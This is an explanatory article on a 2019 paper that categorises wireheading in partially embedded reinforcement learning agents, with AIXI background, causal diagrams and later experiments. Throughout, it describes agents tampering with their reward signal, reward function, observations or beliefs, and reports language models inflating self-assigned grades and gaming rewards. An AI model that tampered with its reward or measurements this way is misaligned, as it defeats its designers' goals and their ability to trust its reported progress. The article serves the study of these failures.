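# Majha, Sarkar and Zagami's categories of wireheading in partially embedded agents

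## Wireheading and agents that are part of their environment

Wireheading is behaviour in which an agent acts directly on the source of its reward instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage. Neuroscientists first saw it in rats, and AI safety researchers now use the word for machines that learn from a numerical reward. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) classifies the ways such a machine could wirehead by which part of itself it tampers with. Understanding the classification requires knowing how reinforcement learning works and what changes when an agent is part of the world it acts on.

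### From rats to machines

In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, was studying a region of the rat brain that controls sleep when one of his electrodes missed its target. Thompson (1999) reports in *James Olds*, a biographical memoir, that Olds gave this rat a brief current whenever it went to one corner of a large box, and it kept returning to that corner. By giving a small shock for every step in a chosen direction, he could soon steer it almost anywhere in the box. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped maze with mash in both arms and the current delivered halfway down the right one. The rat learned to go to the halfway point and never went on to the food.

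Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation* that rats would press a lever to send current into their own brains. The first rat stimulated itself about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the power, the rat pressed the lever about seven more times and went to sleep. According to the review *Dopamine and Beyond*, rats will choose this stimulation over food and water.

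Critics objected that the current might activate a feeding centre, in which case the rats were still, in a sense, working for food. Olds and two colleagues tested this in 1971 with much finer electrodes. They found sites where stimulation produced only eating, sites where it produced only drinking, and a fairly wide region where it produced self-stimulation but neither eating nor drinking. The separation was only partial, because some sites gave mixed effects. Still, the brain's reward could occur without the things that normally produce it, and the same can happen in machines.

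Larry Niven coined the word "wireheading" in a 1969 science fiction novella, for people addicted to an electric current in the brain's pleasure centre. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy took up the corresponding problem for machines, whose "reward centre" is software. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as a system raising its reward without a matching improvement on the intended task. People apply the word to several subtly different things, which prompted the post *clarifying wireheading terminology*. Majha and colleagues use it for an agent that corrupts its own internal parts to get maximal reward without achieving the designer's goal.

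*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives an example based on a real bug. In some versions of Super Mario, a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent whose reward is the game score could use the bug to set the score directly, and would then have no reason to play.

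### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system, called an agent, learns from rewards. At each time step t, the agent chooses an action, a_t. The environment then returns an observation, o_t, which is what the agent's sensors report, and a reward signal, r_t, which is a single number. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far, and the policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from the history.

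A good policy earns a high total reward over time. Most formulations give early rewards more weight than late ones by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about a third. The discounted total is called the return. Because the agent rarely knows how the environment will respond, it maximises the expected return, which is the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes.

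Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves around a grid, pushing rocks and diamonds. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The designer wants diamonds in the goal area, but the agent receives only the number. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent gets. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the two agree, but they can differ, and wireheading is one way this can happen.

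### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that carries this scheme to its limit. It does not know which environment it faces, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It discards the programs that conflict with its history, gives more weight to short programs than to long ones, and follows the policy with the highest expected return across those that remain. In simplified notation, the value of a policy π after a history h is

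V(π, h) = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …)

Here q is a program that reads the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The sum Σ_q runs over every program that would have produced the history h. The rewards in the bracket are those q would output from the present step t onwards if π chose the actions, and γ is the discount factor. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so AIXI gives simple explanations much more weight. To get an average, one would divide by the total weight of the programs in the sum, but this divisor is the same for every policy, so omitting it does not change which policy scores highest.

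Suppose that only two programs fit the history, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. A cautious policy would earn a return of 1 under either program. A risky policy would earn nothing under the shorter program and 10 under the longer. AIXI chooses the risky policy because its expected return is 2, compared with 1 for the cautious policy.

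Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can calculate its choices exactly. Hutter's own exposition, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, names this as AIXI's major drawback. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) point out that even as an ideal, AIXI can explore too little, and that a badly chosen initial weighting can permanently spoil its performance. They present AIXI and its variants as models of rational behaviour and don't claim that they are practical. AIXI is still useful for studying wireheading, because when an agent with unlimited computing power fails to do what its designer wanted, a shortage of computing power cannot be the explanation.

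The formula also has no term for the designer's intention. It contains rewards and nothing about how they came to be high.

### Dualistic and embedded agents

The value formula treats the policy π and the program q as separate. They interact only by exchanging actions, observations and rewards, so q cannot rewrite π. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after the philosophical view that mind and matter are separate substances. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think the game is computing the player.

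Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, develop the same comparison with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold the whole game in his head, he affects it only through the controller, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy plays real life. She is made of the same material as everything around her, and whatever can alter the world can alter her too. Demski and Garrabrant list four marks of an agent in Emmy's position:

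- it has no well-defined input and output channels;
- it is smaller than its environment, so it cannot hold a complete model of it;
- it can reason about itself and improve itself;
- it consists of parts similar to the rest of the environment.

Any real machine is like Emmy. Its reward is stored in the memory of a physical computer, and someone, possibly the machine itself, can cover its camera. A theory of fully embedded agents would therefore be a natural way to study wireheading, but even the idea of choosing the best action is unclear for such an agent. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. An agent that understands itself perfectly may know in advance which bill it will take. The other choice then has probability zero, and the standard formula for its expected value, which conditions on the action, requires a division by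 zero. In another version, the agent decides by searching for proofs. It can prove that taking the ten would be worth nothing and take the five for that reason, which makes the proof valid.

There are several proposals for a better theory. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of one that gives AIXI access to a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs which may consult the same device. This puts the agent on the same computational level as the environments it reasons about, but it still assumes unlimited computation. In another proposal, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, the agent is just a collection of bits inside the environment's computation. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. They also analyse the most direct fix, in which AIXI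 treats its actions and what it perceives as one sequence to predict. If an adversary picks the actions, this version can fail to learn an environment that simply returns each action as a reward, although a technical correction restores learning when the environment is deterministic. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a more elaborate framework for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Its main subject is how agents predict and cooperate with one another, rather than tampering.

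In 2019 Majha and colleagues judged that a theory of full embedding had "so far proven elusive", and they modelled only partial embedding. They start from AIXI and let the agent's actions affect one or more of its own parts as well as the outside world. They call the result a partially embedded agent. Most of the mathematics still applies, since there is still a history, a policy and an expected return to maximise. But the model leaves out much of Emmy's predicament, because a partially embedded agent may still be larger than its environment and need not predict its own choices. This seems a reasonable simplification for studying tampering, since an agent can tamper with its reward as soon as its actions can affect the reward, whether or not it has solved the puzzle of the two bills.

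### Reading a causal influence diagram

Majha and colleagues show such routes with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how quantities can affect one another. Everitt and colleagues draw the agent's decisions as squares, the quantity it tries to maximise as a diamond, and everything else as circles. A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first can causally influence the second. A dotted arrow into a square marks information the agent has when it decides. The definition in *Agent Incentives* (2021) does not allow the arrows to form a loop, so a diagram of a long interaction has separate nodes for each time step.

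Three nodes are enough for the grid of rocks and diamonds:

action → state → reward

The action changes the state, meaning the positions of the agent, the rocks and the diamonds, and the state determines the reward. Because actions affect the reward only through the state, the agent can raise its reward only by rearranging the grid, as the designer intended.

Now suppose that the program counting the diamonds runs on a computer the agent can reach, and that one available action overwrites the count. The diagram then has a second arrow, directly from action to reward. The agent can still push diamonds, but if having one diamond in the goal area earns 1 per step and overwriting the count earns 100, a policy that maximises expected return will overwrite the count instead. Majha and colleagues colour the arrow from action to state green in their diagrams, and arrows from the action to the agent's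 own parts red.

An arrow in these diagrams means that one thing can depend on another, but the actual dependence may be zero. For example, the action might reach the counter's memory but have no useful effect there. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a diagram can prove that an incentive is absent, but never that one is present. If no path leads from the agent's actions through some part of the system to its reward, the agent has no reason to influence that part as a way of getting reward. If there is a path, whether the agent has such a reason depends on the actual numbers.

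### Where the paper came from

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami did most of their work on the paper at the third AI Safety Camp, in Avila, Spain, where small teams take on research projects. They thank Tom Everitt, who helped develop causal influence diagrams, for feedback on their proposal. The paper appeared on arXiv on 21 June 2019. The computer science bibliography dblp, in its entry *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* (2019), lists it as a poster paper at the AI safety workshop held in Macao on 11 and 12 August 2019, alongside the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI).

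The paper aims to catalogue the ways a partially embedded agent can wirehead and demonstrate them in simulation with AIXIjs, a software platform for running approximations of AIXI. It also proposes a formal definition of an agent vulnerable to wireheading, and conjectures that only one other kind of misalignment exists, in which the agent exploits a badly written reward function without altering it.

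## The six parts an agent can tamper with

Majha and colleagues find six kinds of wireheading by drawing four causal influence diagrams, each showing more of the agent's machinery than the one before. They number the red arrows, which run from the agent's action to its own parts:

1. the reward signal, r_t
2. the reward function, R_t
3. the observation, o_t
4. the observation function, O_t
5. the belief, b_t
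6. the belief update function, B_t

A solid red arrow marks tampering that could raise the agent's reward, and a dashed one marks tampering that could not. Tampering can raise the reward only if the reward depends on the altered part, so an agent whose reward depends directly on the true state of the world cannot raise its reward by falsifying its observations.

The paper's usual example is a cleaning robot. Suppose it has 10 steps in a dirty room and gets a reward of 1 for each step that registers as clean. Cleaning takes 4 steps, so a robot that cleans has a return of 6, ignoring discounting. Tampering of any kind takes 1 step. If it works, the other 9 steps register as clean and the return is 9. If it doesn't, the room stays dirty and the return is 0.

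### Reward signal and reward function

The first diagram modifies AIXI so that the agent's actions can directly change its observation and reward. The state determines both, and the designer wants the agent to affect them only by changing the state. But the robot may also be able to overwrite the reward signal, the number in its memory. This is kind 1, and it gives a reward of 9, while cleaning gives 6. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess-playing agent that receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will alter its sensors so that they always report 1.

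The reward signal is a new number at every step, so a single overwrite lasts for one step. To make the change last, the robot must either overwrite the signal at every step or cut the connection that delivers the true number. Both methods can earn 9, but repeating the overwrite leaves the robot no time to do anything else.

The second diagram adds the human designer, who tries to express what she wants as an initial reward function, R_0, and also specifies an initial observation function, O_0. From then on the reward function follows the equation

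R_t = f_R(R_(t−1), s_t, a_t)

The reward function at time t depends on the previous reward function, the state and the agent's action. In kind 2, the agent rewrites the function so that every state earns the maximum. Because each reward function depends on the previous one, the edit carries forward until something reverses it. The robot again earns 9, whether or not the room is clean.

This assumes that the robot, like AIXI, maximises the rewards it will actually receive. A robot that scored its plans with its current reward function would value the dirty room at 0, whatever the edited function returned later.

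### Observations

Both diagrams already contain dashed arrows to the agent's observations. If reward depends on the true state, a robot that tapes a photograph of a clean floor over its camera earns 0. It might still gain by wiping the lens, because better observations help it choose better actions. The dashed arrows are therefore best read as meaning that the agent has no motive to falsify its observations, though it may have one to improve them.

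Majha and colleagues then argue that real rewards always depend on some observation of the state. A robot has no access to the cleanliness of a room except through sensors. Their third diagram accordingly has

r_t = R_t(o_t)

and the arrows to the observation and the observation function become solid. In kind 3, the agent replaces its observation with whichever one earns the most, as with the photograph. In kind 4, it changes the mapping from states to observations, for example by editing its image-processing software to erase dirt. Either now earns 9. A false observation lasts for one step unless the agent keeps supplying it, whereas an edited observation function persists in the same way as an edited reward function.

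The border between the two is not sharp. The photograph gives the camera a false image, but it also changes how the camera responds to every state of the room. Majha and colleagues acknowledge that it is also hard to decide where the state ends and the observation begins, and they loosely define observations as the part of the world that directly affects the sensors.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates Ring and Orseau's argument about how confident an agent must be that such tampering will work. The argument uses a "delusion box", a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite everything it perceives, including its reward. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, let 1 be the highest reward per step, and let r be the average reward for honest work if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most rp +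 (1 − p), because honest work might earn as much as 1 in a world without the box. The agent is therefore certain to prefer the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). For the cleaning robot, whose honest average is 0.6, that is about 71%. Exploration can push p as close to 1 as necessary, so Ring and Orseau conclude that a reinforcement learning agent will end up using the box.

### Beliefs

Hibbard's proposed solution is to calculate reward in two stages. The agent first infers a model of the world from its past actions and observations, then scores the state of that model. Hibbard compares this to an owner's confidence that the dogs are resting happily in the kitchen while they are out of sight. That confidence is based on earlier evidence, so putting on a blindfold would not increase it.

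Covering the camera should therefore not change the robot's belief that the room is dirty. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that the room is clean, and earns its reward whenever that probability is above 50%. A covered camera shows black whether the room is clean or dirty, so the image is no evidence either way, the probability stays at 10%, and the return is 0. In one of Hibbard's examples, blocking the senses even makes the agent worse off. The agent earns 1 for correctly predicting a variable that changes at random from time to time. It averages 0.875 a step if it keeps watching, but 0.5 if it overwrites its observations, because it can then only guess.

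This protection depends on how the agent updates its beliefs. Majha and colleagues note that exact Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, is rarely practical for an embedded agent, so the belief update function is usually an approximation. A crude approximation might ignore the cover and treat "no dirt in view" as a sign of cleanliness. If no dirt is in view 100% of the time in a clean room and 5% of the time in a dirty one, the probability of a clean room rises from 10% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%. The robot then earns 9 for covering its camera after all.

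The fourth diagram also exposes two new parts, the agent's belief and the function that updates it. The belief is b_t = B_t(s_t | history), where B_t is the update function, and the reward is R_t(b_t). Tampering with either part earns the agent a reward of 9. In kind 5, the agent writes the most rewarding belief directly into memory. The next update would normally replace that belief, so to make the change last, the agent must disconnect the belief from the update function. In kind 6, the agent replaces the update function with one that always returns the most rewarding belief, and the change persists.

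Majha and colleagues say it is unclear whether exact Bayesian updating would prevent this, even though it leaves an agent no freedom to believe what it likes. They imagine a robot that updates perfectly but can also inspect and modify its memory, and suggest that it may edit the stored belief. Their doubt seems justified, because Bayes' rule specifies which belief follows from the evidence but doesn't protect the memory that stores that belief.

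The robot's returns under the three arrangements are as follows.

| What the robot does | Reward depends on the state | Reward depends on the observation | Reward depends on the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the room | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tampers with reward signal (1) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Tampers with reward function (2) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Tampers with observation (3) | 0 | 9 | 0, or 9 if updating is crude |
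| Tampers with observation function (4) | 0 | 9 | 0, or 9 if updating is crude |
| Tampers with belief (5) | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Tampers with belief update function (6) | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Moving the reward from observations to beliefs removes one opportunity and creates another, while the first two kinds pay in every column.

### The AIXIjs demonstrations

Majha and colleagues tested part of this scheme in AIXIjs. The master's thesis *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) introduced both the software and the first wireheading demonstration. The agent moves around a square grid, with small penalties for moving and larger ones for hitting walls. A dispenser somewhere in the grid gives a large reward with a fixed probability whenever the agent is on its tile. The agent can recognise the dispenser only by standing there and seeing whether a reward arrives.

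The software approximates AIXI's planning with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and runs more simulations of the branches that have gone well so far. It looks ahead only a limited number of steps, called the planning horizon.

Aslanides added a blue tile to this grid. The tile replaces every later reward signal with the largest whole number JavaScript can safely handle, about 10^16. The agent at first searched for the dispenser, but when the blue tile came within its horizon of 6 steps, the agent went straight there. Afterwards it had no reason to do anything useful, because every action earned the same reward.

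This existing demonstration covers kind 1. Majha and colleagues built three more by changing what the blue tile does:

- for kind 2, it rewrites the reward function so that every state earns the maximum;
- for kind 3, it replaces all future observations with the sight of dispensers that always pay;
- for kind 4, it rewrites the observation function so that every location looks like such a dispenser.

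Majha and colleagues did not test kinds 5 and 6. They used grids with 7 to 20 tiles a side. The agents sometimes missed the opportunity to tamper, which the researchers attribute to limited computing power, but tampered consistently once the planning horizon was long enough.

These are demonstrations more than measurements, because the paper gives no number of runs or success rates to support the word "consistently". The agent knew the whole map in advance except for the dispenser's location, so it did not have to discover that the blue tile would corrupt its reward. The demonstrations therefore show that a planner will choose tampering when its model of the world includes the option, which is close to what the mathematics already implies.

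The large reward in the first demonstration makes tampering an even easier choice. The theory usually takes rewards between 0 and 1, but here tampering gives a reward of 10^16. One tampered step outweighs any feasible amount of honest work, so the agent only needs to see that it can reach the tile.

### Why the horizon matters

With rewards between 0 and 1, reaching the tile may not be enough. Suppose that a dispenser 2 steps away pays 0.7 a step on average, and a tampering tile 5 steps away pays 1 a step. Over a horizon of m steps, where m is at least 5, the two returns are

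honest return = 0.7(m − 2)

tampering return = m − 5

The two returns are equal at m = 12. An agent that looks 10 steps ahead will go to the dispenser, which returns 5.6, compared with 5 for tampering. An agent that looks 20 steps ahead will tamper, because that returns 15, compared with 12.6 for the dispenser. So an agent that looks well behaved can start tampering when someone improves its planning, even if its reward function and map stay the same.

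The horizon at which tampering becomes the better choice depends on how much reward the agent can get without tampering. If the dispenser gave a reward of 0.9 per step, the agent would need a horizon of more than 32 steps for tampering to yield more. Discounting has a similar effect. An agent with no fixed horizon prefers the tampering tile when γ³ is greater than 0.7, which means a discount factor above about 0.89.

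A longer horizon is not always enough. The agent in AIXIjs has five actions (four directions and standing still), so there are 15,625 possible sequences of 6 actions and about 244 million of 12. Aslanides's standard setting was 600 simulations per decision. The planner also wastes some of these on moves that cancel out, such as going left and then right, because it has no built-in rule to exclude them. Aslanides found that lengthening the horizon alone changed performance little, because the number of simulations required grows exponentially with the horizon. Majha and colleagues mention raising the horizon but don't mention raising the number of simulations, which makes their result harder to interpret.

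### Agents that have to learn

Majha and colleagues suggested that future work connect AIXI approximations written in Python to DeepMind's test environments, described in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). Each environment gives the agent a reward. Some also have a hidden score that measures what the designer wants, for cases where the reward could differ from it.

In the Tomato Watering environment, the agent should walk over tomato plants to water them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered. While the agent stands on a certain tile, it has a bucket over its head and every plant looks watered. The agent is then tampering with the observation or the observation function, in a setting where reward depends on what it sees.

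Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both saw the whole grid at every step but had no information about what the bucket did, and both learned to use it instead of watering the tomatoes. This is better evidence that agents can discover tampering than the AIXIjs demonstrations. It also casts doubt on Majha and colleagues' statement that, as far as they knew, an AIXIjs demo was the only earlier experimental test of wireheading theory, because the tomato result was already two years old.

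Another of the environments falls outside the six kinds. An agent on its way to a gold coin can drink whisky for a small reward, but the whisky changes its exploration rate so that it mostly moves at random. The agent alters one of its own parts, but that part does not feed into its reward, and the agent ends up earning less.

In June 2026 researchers returned to these environments with language models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted nine of them to text and tested four models without any special training. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps from five random seeds. The prompt showed the grid, the agent's symbol, the four available moves and the last few steps, but did not mention a goal or a reward. The average scores in Tomato Watering were:

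| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Çağatan and Zhao interpret the large gaps for the two GPT models as consistent with exploiting the observation channel. The identical scores for Qwen3-235B-Instruct suggest that it never used the bucket. But none of the models could see its reward, so the gaps show only that some of them spent time at the bucket, not that they went there to earn more.

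In the second half of the study, Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, so reward did shape their behaviour. They used four environments, leaving out Tomato Watering. In one of these, a boat race, the agent should complete laps but can collect the same reward by moving back and forth over a single tile. The two largest models ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, while completing laps would have given a hidden score of about 50. This is specification gaming, because the models exploited a badly written reward function without altering anything. The study therefore concerns only kinds 3 and 4, and only in models that were not pursuing the reward.

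The experiments in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* come closer to kind 1. Two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, graded their own work on three tasks. When the grades determined their reward, the models inflated them substantially, especially on ambiguous tasks such as summarisation, without becoming more accurate. Separating the grades from the reward reduced the inflation, although some overconfidence could remain. The experimenters had the models produce the reward signal themselves, so the models could control it without breaking into anything.

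## How the paper defines wireheading, and how its list compares with others

The six red arrows show where an agent could tamper with itself. Majha and colleagues give five definitions to determine which agents count as vulnerable to wireheading. They wanted the definitions to apply to every model of intelligence, degree of embedding and environment. They define vulnerability by the agent's policy because a designer ultimately cares about what the agent does, not how it represents its reward internally.

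### The five definitions

Let q be the program that specifies an environment, and let Π(q) be the set of all possible policies in it.

1. An agent is dualistic if no causal arrow runs from its action a_t to any node except the state s_t. Its set of policies is Π_D(q).
2. An agent is partially embedded if it is not dualistic. Its set of policies is Π_P(q).
3. An environment q is non-simple if Π(q) ≠ Π_D(q) and Π(q) ≠ Π_P(q).
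4. A partially embedded agent is wirehead-vulnerable if Π_D(q) ≠ Π_P(q) in each non-simple environment q.
5. A partially embedded agent is strongly wirehead-vulnerable if Π_D(q) ∩ Π_P(q) = ∅ in each non-simple environment q, which means that the two sets have no policy in common.

The definition is based on a difference in behaviour between an agent that can reach its own parts and one that can't. But the paper does not specify whether Π_D(q) and Π_P(q) contain the policies each agent could follow or the ones it would choose.

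If these sets contain the policies each agent could follow, then Π_P(q) = Π(q), because a partially embedded agent can do everything a dualistic one can and its set therefore contains every possible policy. Every environment would then be simple, which makes any claim about "each non-simple environment" trivially true. Every partially embedded agent would therefore be strongly wirehead-vulnerable, including one that never tampers with anything.

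The definitions make more sense if the sets contain the policies each agent would choose, meaning those with the highest expected return. An environment is then non-simple if each agent would reject at least one policy. This excludes, for example, a room that registers as clean whatever the robot does, because every policy has the same expected return. The paper's abstract supports this reading, as it describes vulnerable agents as ones that "choose to behave differently" from dualistic agents.

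The 10-step cleaning robot example illustrates the definitions. A dualistic robot always cleans and gets a return of 6. A partially embedded robot's behavior depends on how long it takes to tamper with the reward signal.

| Steps needed to tamper | Return from tampering | Partially embedded robot chooses | Compared with the dualistic robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Tampering | No policy in common |
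| 4 | 6 | Either | Some policies in common |
| 5 | 5 | Cleaning | Same policies |

The last row shows a problem with Definition 4, which requires a difference in every non-simple environment. When the robot's casing takes 5 steps to open, the robot cleans the room, and there is no difference. That single environment makes the robot "not vulnerable", even though it would tamper at once if the casing were loose. Almost any agent has some environment in which tampering is possible but not worthwhile, so almost no agent would meet the definition.

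Replacing "each" with "some" would fix this, but then nearly every reward maximiser would qualify, because tampering is easy in at least one environment. It would be more useful to specify the environments where the designer plans to use the agent, and check whether the two sets differ in any of them.

Another difficulty, which Majha and colleagues admit, is that their definition may wrongly include agents that correct a human mistake. They find it hard to imagine why an agent would repair its own faulty reward function without a human's involvement. They think it more likely that an agent would improve its observation function, as a robot does when it wipes its lens. A dualistic robot cannot wipe its lens, so the two robots' policies differ and the helpful one counts as a wireheader. Majha and colleagues see a trade-off, because forbidding an agent to correct mistakes makes it more predictable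 but less able to improve itself.

An experiment in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026) is a less clear case. A learning agent has a reward with a provable upper limit and an action that tampers with it. The best policy tampers once or twice per episode and still completes the task, but an agent trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, wireheads and fails to learn the task. Even the best policy differs from a dualistic agent's, although it achieves the designer's goal. The PPO agent's failure is in what it learned, so comparing best policies cannot reveal it.

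### Where the agent ends

The definitions also depend on where someone draws the line between the agent and its environment. In the AIXIjs demonstrations, the blue tile changes the subroutine for rewards and observations, and both the tile and the subroutine belong to the simulated world. An agent that steps on the tile has affected only the state of its environment, so by Definition 1 it is dualistic. It counts as a wireheader only if someone labels that subroutine "the reward function" and treats it as part of the agent.

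This relabelling works in general. Take an agent that can alter its reward function R_t, and define a larger state that includes the function:

s′_t = (s_t, R_t)

R′(s′_t) = R_t(s_t) = r_t

The new reward function R′ never changes. It applies whichever function is in the second half of the state. The agent's actions now affect only the state, but every sequence of actions earns the same rewards as before, so the best policy is the same. The same behavior can therefore be described as a partially embedded agent wireheading or as a dualistic agent finding a state with very high reward.

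Everitt and colleagues accept this consequence for their own account, writing that reward function tampering "cannot be determined in a standard MDP". A Markov decision process (MDP), the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, specifies only states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In one version of their grid of rocks and diamonds, special tiles switch the reward for rocks and the reward for diamonds between −1 and +1, and a "user" tile resets both to the intended values. A standard agent's best policy is to set both rewards to +1 and collect every rock and diamond. This counts as tampering only if we add that the special tiles represent a reward function, and that the designer expects the agent to leave them alone and not to avoid the user.

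Armstrong (2019) argues in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* that whether a behavior counts as wireheading also depends on the designer's goal. Suppose an AI earns reward only when a human tester presses a button, and it tricks the tester into pressing it. This looks like wireheading. But if the tester is a meddlesome inspector and the lab wants the button pressed so that the inspector will leave, the trick does what the lab wanted. Definition 4 cannot distinguish these cases because it omits the designer's goal, which Majha and colleagues do include in their informal definition.

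A follow-up post, *Defining AI wireheading*, tries to define the term without a fixed diagram. An agent wireheads if it manipulates a narrow channel that is supposed to measure progress towards the intended goal, instead of pursuing the goal itself. For example, an AI meant to raise air pressure would be wireheading if it built a small dome around each barometer and pumped in air. An AI that filled the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be badly misaligned, but it would not merely have manipulated the measurement. If the domes grew and merged until one covered the planet, there would be no clear point at which wireheading stopped, so this definition also has a blurred boundary.

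The relabelling argument is weaker for tampering with beliefs. AIXI predicts its observations and rewards, so it can treat changes in them as part of the environment, but it does not predict its own decisions. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, discusses a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits and makes the robot misbehave. A plain AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An edited belief could also distort the agent's decisions if the agent plans with it. Relabelling the belief as part of the environment would preserve the rewards but hide the damage to the planner. Relabelling therefore works well for the four kinds of tampering in the AIXIjs demonstrations, and less well for kinds 5 and 6.

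Recent theory also blurs the division between dualistic and embedded agents. According to *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, an agent that checks its past actions against the ones it should have taken can learn that the environment interferes with its actuators. Wyeth compares two idealised agents with access to a reflective oracle, one that predicts its actions and its environment separately and one that predicts them as a single sequence. Their probabilities agree up to a constant factor, so the first can approximately learn that it is embedded and the second can learn that it isn't. Definition 1 treats embeddedness as a fixed feature of the diagram, but for such agents it is partly something they learn.

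### Everitt and Hutter's diagram

Majha and colleagues took their general approach from Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*. Everitt and Hutter first draw a causal graph with a node for everything the agent could influence. They then ask whether each node can mislead, and whether the agent's actions or some other cause can modify it. For a function, the first question includes whether the designer specified it wrongly.

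Majha, Sarkar and Zagami apply this method to an agent with a preprogrammed reward function, which a human writes before launch and never updates. The diagram has three red arrows, pointing to the reward signal, the reward function and the observation. Here are some of their examples. Only the boat race has happened.

| Part | The agent modifies it | It misleads without modification |
|---|---|---|
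| Reward signal | A program that maintains computers finds the variable holding its reward, raises it and encrypts the system to protect it | A misspecified reward function produces a misleading signal |
| Reward function | An agent designs its own software update, which always gives the maximum reward | A boat in a racing game circles to collect points instead of finishing |
| Observation | A surveillance agent that earns reward for low crime short-circuits its cameras | A vacuum cleaner points its sensors at the clean parts of the room |

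The 2019 paper expands on the middle column. It separates the observation from the observation function, which Everitt and Hutter put under one arrow, and adds the belief and the belief update function. It leaves out two other set-ups in the 2018 report: one where a human supplies the rewards while the agent runs, and one where the agent learns its reward function from human data. It also has no arrow to the policy, although Everitt and Hutter's general model of an embedded agent allows actions to alter the policy.

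The two works also measure failure differently. Everitt and Hutter define misalignment as the expected gap between the agent's utility, ũ, and the designer's utility, u, after rescaling both to the same average and spread:

misalignment = E|u − ũ|

They prove that the agent's value to the designer is at least its success by its own standard minus this misalignment. The measure includes the designer's goal, so it need not penalise a robot for wiping its lens. It also doesn't depend on which part of the system someone calls the reward function. But it gives a single number for all misalignment, so it can't be used to distinguish wireheading from other kinds.

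### Is everything else specification gaming?

Majha and colleagues conjecture that all misalignment is either wireheading or specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the design of its reward function. Their example of gaming is the boat race in the table, from the game CoastRunners. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues explain in *Specification gaming* (2020) that the designers wanted the boat to finish quickly but also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track, to make learning easier, which made circling the best policy. This is a clear case of gaming because the boat altered none of its own parts.

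The vacuum cleaner fits neither the narrow definition of wireheading nor that of gaming. It has not corrupted its camera, and its reward function may be sensible and respond correctly to the images it receives. Everitt and Hutter also describe a self-driving car that fits neither definition. The car finds a bug in its GPS receiver and appears to be at its destination without going there. It has exploited a flaw in its observation function but has not changed the function.

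One could save the conjecture by defining specification gaming to include flaws anywhere in the task's design. Krakovna and colleagues use the term this broadly, and they count the training environment as part of the task specification. But they also list reward tampering among the problems to overcome in solving specification gaming. On that usage, wireheading is a kind of specification gaming, so the conjecture has only one category.

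Everitt and colleagues describe tampering with the inputs to a reward function as "a specific variety of gaming", because the agent leaves the function intact but gives it false inputs. This would put kinds 3 and 4 in both of the conjecture's categories. Their usage is not quite consistent, though, because earlier in the same paper they say that reward tampering excludes gaming.

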